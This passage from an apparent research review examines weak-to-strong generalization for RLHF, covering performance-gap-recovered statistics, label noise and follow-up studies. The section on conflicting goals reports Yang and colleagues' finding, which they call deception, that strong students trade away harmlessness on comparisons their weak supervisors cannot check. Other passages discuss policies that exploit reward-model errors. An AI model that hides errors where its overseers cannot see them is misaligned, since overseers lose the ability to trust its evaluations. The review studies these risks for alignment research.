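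For example, suppose the labellers choose the better response in 90% of comparisons, and in the other 10% they choose a worse one because it contains impressive links that don't work. The ceiling model learns to make the same mistakes, so it matches the labellers every time. The weak supervisor matches them 85% of the time. A student that always picks the better response matches them 90% of the time, so its PGR is 5/15, or 33%, which is lower than it would be if the student also copied the labellers' mistakes.

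Later work makes the same choice of ground truth. For example, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) also trains its ceiling model on human preferences. This choice is reasonable if the labels validly capture stable preferences, which Ghafouri and colleagues question, and if those preferences are what the developer wants. The second condition is the one in doubt when RLHF is used on a model that knows more than its judges. Chess avoids the problem because each puzzle comes with its best move, so a student gets credit for finding a move that its supervisor, or most people, would miss.

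### No policy and no shift

Burns and colleagues train a reward model and treat its accuracy as the goal, without going on to train a policy with it. Their experiment therefore resembles the first half of RLHF with a fixed set of comparisons, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls offline RLHF.

A high PGR doesn't show that a student avoids rare errors like the invented court ruling. A student could correct most of its supervisor's small mistakes but greatly overrate one rare kind of answer, and so produce a worse policy than its supervisor would.

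The researchers list the effect of optimising a policy against a weakly supervised reward model among the questions for future work. They also say that their wider plan for aligning very capable models assumes either that the concepts a student learns from weak labels can withstand optimisation, or that a small amount of optimisation will be enough. If neither is true, they suggest that people could ask the student questions directly, such as whether some code is safe to run, without using its judgements as a reward to train another model. This would avoid much of the risk that policy training exploits the student's errors, but it would no longer be RLHF. In a talk shortly before the paper appeared, Burns said that the team did not yet know how to get strong results for the full RLHF process.

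### The researchers' own case for the analogy

Burns and colleagues list two main differences between their experiments and the problem they care about, people supervising models far more capable than themselves. First, future models will probably be very good at imitating people, so they may copy human errors more easily than today's students copy a small model's. Second, the pretraining data probably contained questions much like those in the language tasks, along with good human answers, a problem they call pretraining leakage. A future model may have abilities that no text demonstrates, and these could be harder to bring out with weak labels.

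Both differences make the published results look too optimistic. The researchers tested the second with image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. A weak image classifier, AlexNet, was right on 56.6% of test images. A simple classifier trained on AlexNet's labels, using the features of a stronger model, was right on 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when it trained on true labels. The PGR was therefore about 42%. Weak labels can evidently bring out knowledge that a model didn't learn from human answers. But people easily recognise these image categories, so the experiment doesn't show whether weak labels can also bring out knowledge that people lack.

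A 2025 GreaterWrong essay, also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, extends this objection. It argues that if training on weak labels works by moving the student towards the closest good behaviour in its pretraining data, the student's limit in many areas is roughly the best human performance in that data. The essay accepts that the network's other tendencies might carry it somewhat further, but the usual explanation gives less reason to expect success in that case.

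The arguments for the analogy are mainly practical. Earlier research on supervising more capable models was mostly theoretical, while experiments with people mostly used models that those people could still supervise. Replacing the person with a small model makes the supervisor weaker than the student, and lets researchers test ideas quickly on any task with known answers, without recruiting anyone. Because the answers are known, they can also check whether the student was right. Any method that worked would be useful immediately, since it could reduce the human labelling that current models need.

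These reasons support using the experiments to compare methods, but not treating a PGR as a forecast for RLHF. Some conditions are also harder in the experiments than in practice. People judge most answers far better than a GPT-2-level model does, and the researchers' plan assumes a much smaller gap between the first supervisors and the models they supervise than the largest gap in the experiments. However, reward modelling still did poorly when the gap was smaller. The researchers propose a more direct check, in which people of limited ability, such as primary-school pupils, supervise a strong model.

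### A limit of RLHF or a noisy benchmark?

The first version of the paper concludes that simple RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. The version published in 2024 keeps the low reward-modelling figures but says in its introduction only that simple RLHF "may scale poorly". How much the figures support either claim depends on why the PGR was so low.

People often disagree about preferences, which makes the labels noisy, but random errors in the test labels don't lower the PGR on average. These errors shrink differences in accuracy by a factor of $1-2\rho$, the same factor by which they shrink win rates towards one half. The factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the PGR.

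Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling model are really right 70%, 72% and 90% of the time. With a quarter of the test labels flipped, they appear right 60%, 61% and 70% of the time. The PGR is 10% in both cases.

Random errors make the PGR harder to measure. With 5,000 test comparisons, the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about 0.7 percentage points, almost as large as the apparent gain in this example. But chance should produce some high PGRs as well as low ones, and the measured PGRs were low for nearly every combination of supervisor and student.

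Label errors could have a larger effect if they are spread unevenly across prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts tend to produce more disagreement. If the student improved mainly on such prompts, while the ceiling model's other advantages were on clearer ones, the noise would hide more of the student's gain than of the ceiling's. Among public datasets, the same paper counts 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF as noisy, but under 4% in HelpSteer. OpenAI's comparisons are private, so outsiders can't check how noisy they are.

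Errors in the training labels are harder to assess because they affect all three models. They make the supervisor worse, which should hurt the student, but they also lower the ceiling, which makes the remaining gap easier to close. Habits that the labellers share would lower the PGR more predictably, as in the example of the broken links, because the ceiling model learns them directly from the labellers while the student learns them only through the supervisor.

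Generative fine-tuning added 10 to 20 points to the PGR without changing the human labels or the test, which is the best evidence against blaming the benchmark alone. The result supports Burns and colleagues' suggestion that pretrained models may not represent the comparison task clearly. A model pretrained on a lot of scientific text may already represent the answer to a science question before fine-tuning, but it is less likely to represent how one company's labellers weigh a thorough answer against a concise one.

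Some of that knowledge can't come from pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A student can't work out from general knowledge which instruction applied, so it has to learn this from the labels, and a weak supervisor may pass on only part of it. This would limit how well a student learns conventions from weak supervision, but a student that recovers few of a company's conventions might still recognise a security flaw that its supervisor missed.

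The low figure isn't a fixed limit under either explanation. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents found a method with a PGR of 0.97 on public chat comparisons, against 0.23 for the best earlier method the researchers tuned by hand. Another of the agents' methods brought no significant gain on Anthropic's production data. The original 10% is stronger evidence that ordinary fine-tuning was a poor way to extract human preferences from those base models than that RLHF must fail once its judges are less capable than the model they judge. An experiment to test the claim about RLHF would have to train a policy and use comparisons that have correct answers the judges don't know.

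## Later experiments with preference labels and policy training

Burns and colleagues trained a student model to predict preferences but did not use it to train a policy. Later experiments have added this step and other parts of RLHF that they left out, such as unfamiliar data and conflicting goals, though rarely more than one or two at a time.

### Policies trained on a small model's choices

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained policies on a judge's choices between responses, as in RLHF. Their judge was OPT-125M, which has only 125 million parameters.

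1. They trained OPT-125M with DPO on human labels for part of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.
2. OPT-125M then chose a response in each of the remaining comparisons, picking the one whose probability its own DPO training had raised more.
3. They trained a larger model with DPO on those choices, and a second copy on the human labels for the same comparisons.

A separate "gold" reward model scored the answers that the two copies gave to test prompts:

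| Student | Trained on OPT-125M's choices | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.90 | 7.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.52 | 8.20 |
| Gemma-7B | 7.49 | 7.28 |

The small model's choices gave a slightly higher score every time. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts for five of these students and rated the two copies about equally good. The size of the judge also made little difference. OPT-1.3B scored 4.84 with the smallest judge, 4.78 with a judge of its own size and 4.91 with Llama-3-8B. It scored 4.52 with GPT-4 as the judge, which was given only instructions and not trained on the human labels.

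This result may be a less striking success for weak supervision than it appears, because OPT-125M's labels may have been no less accurate than the human ones. Tao and Li found that when the two disagreed, the response OPT-125M chose was the better one nearly half the time.

Afzali and colleagues repeated the procedure and counted how often the small model's choices matched the human labels. On the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, OPT-125M matched 52.1% of the labels, barely better than chance. If the mismatches were random flips with probability $\rho$, it would take $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ of the model's choices to equal one clean label, so 100,000 choices would be equivalent to fewer than 200 clean labels.

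Noise in the human labels makes the small model look worse than it is. Suppose 39% of the human labels are wrong, as one estimate for this dataset suggests, and the small model's errors are independent of the human errors. Then choices that match the human labels 52.1% of the time are right about 60% of the time, and 100,000 of them are worth about 3,600 clean labels. That is still few, so it is puzzling that the resulting policies are as good as those trained on human labels. One possibility is that the small model consistently favors something, such as a style, that the scoring model also rewards. A policy trained on random labels would help settle this, but neither study includes one in its main comparison.

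#### Trusting the confident labels

Afzali and colleagues improved the small judge by training it as a reward model, which raised its agreement with human labels to 63.8%. They also gave each comparison a weight in the policy's loss,

$$C = 2\,(p - 0.5),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge gives to its own choice. A choice made with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.8, one made with 60% confidence has a weight of 0.2, and a toss-up counts for nothing.

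The judges, OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, were trained on 30% of the human labels and then labelled the other 70% of the comparisons to train OPT-13B and Qwen2.5-14B. Afzali and colleagues measured how often a reward model scored the trained policy's answer higher than the same model's answer before preference training, so 50% means no improvement. Averaged over both pairs of models, three datasets and three training methods, the rate was 69.1% with the weighted labels, 65.8% with human labels on the same comparisons, and 65.7% with Tao and Li's procedure.

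The weighted method beat Tao and Li's procedure by 3.4 points, but it also used a better judge, so the comparison doesn't show how much the weights contributed. Each result also comes from a single training run. A further test compared the weighted method using 30% of the human labels with DPO using all of them. The weighted method did better in seven of eight cases, but lost by 2 points with OPT-1.3B on the combined data.

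Confidence weighting works when the judge is unsure about the comparisons it gets wrong. If people are certain that the well-commented program is the safe one, the method would give their labels nearly full weight and strengthen their mistake. Human labels also rarely come with a probability to use as a weight.

### Reward models on unfamiliar data

During training, a policy writes responses unlike those the judges saw, so its reward model has to score unfamiliar data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* studies a related problem by training reward models on one preference dataset and testing them on others. Three of its datasets concern helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three concern harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). The teacher is a Llama model with 1 billion parameters or a Qwen model with 1.7 billion, and the student is an 8-billion-parameter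 model from the same family. The teacher trains on half of the training data and labels the other half with probabilities.

These are some of the accuracies, averaged over three runs. The last column is for a strong model trained on true labels from the same training dataset.

| Models and training data | Test data | Teacher | Student | Anchored student | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 77.6% | 79.3% |
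| | UltraFeedback | 63.9% | 68.7% | 71.8% | 73.5% |
| | Anthropic Helpful | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama, Anthropic Harmless | Anthropic Harmless | 70.0% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% |
| | RAIL | 88.5% | 88.5% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 72.7% | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| | Anthropic Helpful | 59.4% | 59.4% | 56.8% | 58.4% |

A student that does well on the dataset it was trained on can do little better than guessing on another. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 drops from 75.7% accuracy there to 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful. A student's advantage over its teacher can also disappear. The Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless beats its teacher by 3.1 points on that dataset but has no advantage on RAIL. With Burns and colleagues' confidence loss, a Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF beats its teacher by 1.2 points on that dataset but trails it by 0.4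 points on Anthropic Harmless.

But these cases aren't typical. The ordinary student beats its teacher in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar data. Its average advantage across all 24 is 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 points on familiar data. Weak-to-strong gains therefore persist fairly well on unfamiliar data, even though both teacher and student become less accurate.

The researchers also separated the accuracy lost to weak labels from the accuracy lost to changing datasets. On unfamiliar data, the ordinary student is 6.4 points less accurate than a strong model trained on true labels from the test dataset. A strong model trained on true labels from a different dataset loses 5.2 of those points, so weak labels account for the other 1.2.

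Some of the 5.2 points may be impossible to recover, because the criteria for the better response differ between datasets, and a reward model can't match two sets of labels that conflict. People compared the responses in Anthropic's data, while UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings on several scales. The preferred response is the longer one in 38% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs.

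#### Anchoring the student

Training on weak labels may overwrite general knowledge about good answers with features of a single dataset. To limit this, the researchers penalise changes in the student's internal representations. They keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model and add to the loss

$$\lambda \times \big(\text{average squared difference between the two models' last-layer activations}\big),$$

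calculated only on the words of the responses. The weak labels still determine what the student learns, but it becomes costly to move far from where it began.

Weak labels lower performance on unfamiliar data by an average of 1.2 points without anchoring and 0.2 points with it. With HelpSteer3 as training data, anchoring works better on balance than early stopping, training fewer parameters or penalizing changes to the weights, although the weight penalty does better on UltraFeedback. The strongest anchoring (the largest $\lambda$) keeps the student closest to the pretrained model but leaves it less accurate than the weakest anchoring does.

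It also fails in the last row of the table, where the Qwen student scores 2.6 points below its teacher. The strong model trained on true HelpSteer3 labels also scores below the small teacher there, so the weak labels can't fully explain the failure.

The distribution shift in this study comes from swapping datasets, whereas in RLHF the policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates. The study's closest test of this is choosing the best of four responses. Anchoring raised the rate at which Llama reward models picked the right response by 2.2 points on average, but a set of four would rarely include a response like the invented court ruling.

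### A PGR of 1,537.5%

The Qwen student with the confidence loss also shows how PGR can go wrong. On PKU-SafeRLHF its teacher scores 87.97%, the strong model trained on true labels 88.05%, and the student 89.20%, so

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{89.20 - 87.97}{88.05 - 87.97} = \frac{1.23}{0.08} \approx 1{,}537.5\%.$$

The test set has 1,222 comparisons, so each one accounts for 0.08 percentage points of accuracy. On average, the ceiling model got one more comparison right than the teacher, and the student got 15 more right than the teacher. If the ceiling model had instead got one fewer right than the teacher, the same student would have had a PGR of about −1,500%. The teacher's and the ceiling model's accuracies each varied by 0.4 to 0.5 points between training runs, so chance determines whether the gap between them is positive or negative.

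The general problem is the division. Let $G$ be the gap between teacher and ceiling, $P$ the PGR, and $s_s$, $s_c$ and $s_w$ the standard errors of the student's, ceiling's and weak teacher's accuracies. If these errors are independent, the standard error of the PGR is approximately

$$\frac{1}{G}\sqrt{s_s^2 + P^2 s_c^2 + (1-P)^2 s_w^2}.$$

If each accuracy has a standard error of 0.5 points and the PGR is 50%, the approximate standard error of the PGR is 6 percentage points when the gap is 10 points and 31 when the gap is 2. The approximation also fails once the gap is no larger than its own standard error, because the true gap might then be zero or negative.

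The study's PGRs range from about −1,600% to 4,200%, so their average would depend almost entirely on the datasets with the smallest gaps. The researchers also report the gain in percentage points, which doesn't have this problem. For the student above, the gain is 1.23 points, a modest improvement.

### Conflicting goals

RLHF usually trains a model for several goals at once, and these can conflict. Answering a dangerous question helpfully can cause harm, so a student may have to give up some harmlessness to become more helpful. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a strong student gives up harmlessness in cases where its weak supervisor would notice.

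The supervisor learned from 4,000 comparisons about harmlessness, then labelled another 4,000 for the student. The test set contained 4,000 more. The models were GPT-2 and OPT in various sizes. One group of students learned only from the supervisor's harmlessness labels, while another also learned from 4,000 correctly labelled comparisons about helpfulness. In a cruder version of the conflict, the loss directly rewarded the student for strengthening its existing preferences for harmful answers.

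The measure uses the test comparisons that a student gets right without the second goal but wrong with it. It is the share of these that the strong model "knows" and the supervisor doesn't. A model knows a comparison if, after training on true labels, it gives the right answer a probability of at least 75%. If the second goal makes the student get 100 comparisons wrong that it would otherwise get right, and 30 of them are known only to the strong model, the score is 0.3.

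In the reward-modelling experiments, every score was around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2. Scores were higher with stronger students and weaker supervisors. The pattern was similar when the student received only choices and was trained as a policy with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The SimPO experiments also included Mistral-7B.

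Yang and colleagues call this deception, and suggest that strong students can tell what their supervisors don't know. The score alone doesn't show that, because a stronger student knows the answer to more comparisons that its supervisor doesn't, so more of its losses would fall on those comparisons by chance. They checked for this effect with GPT-2-XL as the supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the share of such comparisons.

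A simpler mechanism could still explain the rest. When the supervisor's probabilities are close to 0.5, a small shift in the student's log-odds is enough to change its answer. Suppose the supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 in one comparison and 0.9 in another, and the student reproduces both. If the second goal lowers the student's log-odds for the right answer by 0.5 in each comparison, the probabilities drop to 0.43 and 0.85. The student's answer changes only in the first comparison, where the supervisor was uncertain, and this doesn't require the student to represent that uncertainty.

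The same mechanism would explain why one proposed remedy failed. When Yang and colleagues trained students only on correct, confident labels, the score didn't fall. This filter removes all labels from the comparisons the supervisor is unsure about, so no label there opposes the second goal. Passing the labels through a model of intermediate size did lower the score, though far from completely.

Where the errors fall matters for safety whether or not the student intends them. A developer who evaluates the student with the same supervisor will miss the mistakes caused by the second goal, and so underestimate how much accuracy the student lost by pursuing it.

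### Transferring a change in behaviour

A small model can also supervise a large one without labelling anything. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, compare the small model before and after its own preference training and apply the difference to the large model. (This is Wenhong Zhu, not the Zhu who analysed pessimism.) Their target for the strong policy is

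$$\pi_{\mathrm{strong}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{strong,\,ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{weak}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{weak,\,ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty implies that the ratio in brackets reflects the reward that the small model trained on. The strong model keeps its own starting point and knowledge, and takes only the reward from the small model. The number $\gamma$ sets how strongly the reward affects the strong model.

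In the main test, preference training raised the win rate of the small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, from 2.4% to 4.0% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. Transferring that change to Qwen2-7B-Instruct raised the larger model's win rate from 39.7% to 49.6%, while training it directly with DPO on the same preference data left it at 39.3%. The larger model's scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed. Zhu and colleagues don't know why the effect is larger in the strong model than in the weak one.

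When $\gamma$ is below 1, the formula itself amplifies the change, and it would amplify a bias too. Suppose judges who like comments have trained a small model to comment its programs 75% of the time instead of 50%, which triples the odds. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the strong model's odds rise by a factor of $3^2 = 9$. If it also started at 50%, it ends at 90%.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reran this method on newer models, with very different results. The weak models have 3 billion parameters, and the scores are averages of four win rates on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark:

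| Training of the strong model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Imitates the weak model's answers from before its preference training | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Imitates the weak model's answers from after it | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues' transfer | 25.6 | 18.1 |
| Tao and Li's weak labels | 43.5 | 32.6 |
| Contrastive answers | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Here both strong models perform worse with Zhu and colleagues' method than without it. The models differ from those in the original study, and the method depends on a well-chosen $\gamma$, so poor tuning could explain this. Until someone finds the cause, developers can't count on the 10-point gain.

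The method in the last row uses the same change in the weak model, but to generate text. The weak model writes an answer word by word, favouring words that its preference training made more likely. The strong model first imitates these answers and then trains with DPO, which treats each one as better than one of the strong model's own answers, without any check that it is. If the strong model would give the right medication dosage and the weak model a wrong one, this step would push the strong model towards the wrong dosage. On seven tests of general ability, each strong model's accuracy changed by less than one point, so there is no sign of such damage on average, though those tests may not cover the prompts on which the weak model was wrong.

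### When a verifier stands behind the weak model

Two studies from 2026 transfer what a small model learned from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Their results are the clearest evidence that a weak model can improve a much better one, but they provide less evidence about human feedback than they appear to.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the strong student writes its own solutions. The reward for each word is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the small model after reinforcement learning and its probability before, with the usual KL penalty. The optimal policy has the same form as Zhu and colleagues' target, but the student trains on its own responses, as a policy does in RLHF.

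Reinforcement learning had raised the small 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 28.5% to 51.3%. Transferring the change from that training raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 56.7% to 63.1% and Qwen3-4B from 72.5% to 77.6%. Both of these models had scored higher than the small model even before the transfer. When the 7-billion-parameter model instead imitated the small model's final behaviour, its score fell to about 50%. Somerstep and colleagues saw the same danger with imitation in their pirate experiments.

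Like any learned reward, the transferred reward can be overoptimised, even though the original reward in this setting was correct. When both versions of the small model give a word very low probability, the ratio between them can be large and meaningless, and a student trained with too weak a KL penalty drifts towards such words. Feng and colleagues found that a higher transferred reward didn't reliably go with higher accuracy. Training one student on solutions of up to 6,000 tokens (word fragments) instead of 2,000 moved it further in the small model's direction but left it less accurate (45.6% against 48.8%).

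Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, give the small model an even smaller role. The student learns from the verifier directly, and the small model only affects the size of each step. If $g$ is the update that the verifier calls for and $d$ is the direction in which reinforcement learning changed the small model, the student uses

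$$\tilde g = g + \lambda\,(d^\top g)\,d, \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $d$ has length 1. With $g = (3, 4)$, $d = (1, 0)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the update becomes $(6, 4)$. The part along $d$ doubles and the rest stays the same. Because $\tilde g$ is zero only when $g$ is zero, the small model can't create a new stopping point for training or remove an existing one. It can only change how fast the student gets there. In experiments with teachers of about 4 billion parameters and students of about 8 billion, the students reached their teachers' level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than reinforcement learning alone needed.

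In both studies the small model is weak at mathematics, but it was trained by a reliable answer checker that would have given the same verdicts to a model of any size. These experiments therefore test whether a small model can transfer a correct reward signal to a large one. In RLHF with weak judges, the reward is already wrong in places, and Feng and colleagues' method would transfer those errors too. Park and colleagues' guarantee would still hold if a reward model replaced the verifier, but the stopping points it preserves would be those of the faulty reward.

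### Conditions that nobody has tested together

| Study | Source of the training signal | Trains on the policy's own responses? | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and Li; Afzali and colleagues | A small model's choices | No | Mainly a reward model |
| *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* | A small model's probabilities | No policy | The datasets' labels |
| Yang and colleagues | A small model's probabilities or choices, plus a second goal | No | The dataset's labels |
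| Zhu and colleagues | A small model's change under preference training | No | Mainly a language model as judge |
| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | The same kind of change, turned into answers | As rejected answers | Mainly a language model as judge |
| Feng and colleagues | A small model's change under a verifier | Yes | Correct answers |
| Park and colleagues | A verifier, with a small model setting the step size | Yes | Correct answers |

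The last two columns are correlated in an unhelpful way. The studies that train fully on the policy's own responses and score it against correct answers take their signal from a verifier. The studies that take their signal from a small model's judgement evaluate the result with another model or a set of preference labels, so a policy that learned to give false answers that its judges rate highly could still score well.

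Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt come closer to the missing case. Their unreliable supervisors included small models and people working under time limits, and their tasks included mathematics and coding, where answers can be right or wrong. Training with DPO on the supervisors' comparisons did not improve the models beyond what imitation had achieved. The match is incomplete because a person short of time differs from one who lacks the knowledge to judge at all, and because DPO uses no separate reward model. Cai and colleagues cover another part of the missing case by training a policy on its own answers, as judged by noisy verifiers, although the verifiers' faults were simple, such as rejecting an unusual format.

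A full test would combine these pieces in one experiment. Judges who can't recognise a certain kind of error would choose between responses, and the strong model would be able to predict their mistakes. A reward model would be trained on the judges' choices, and the policy would then optimise against that reward model on its own responses for long enough to find the reward model's errors. Hidden correct answers would show how the policy compares with the judges and with the untrained model, and whether its remaining failures are scattered or concentrated in the kind of error the judges can't recognise. The experiment could use programs with hidden security tests, which can determine which program is safe while the judges see only the code and its comments.
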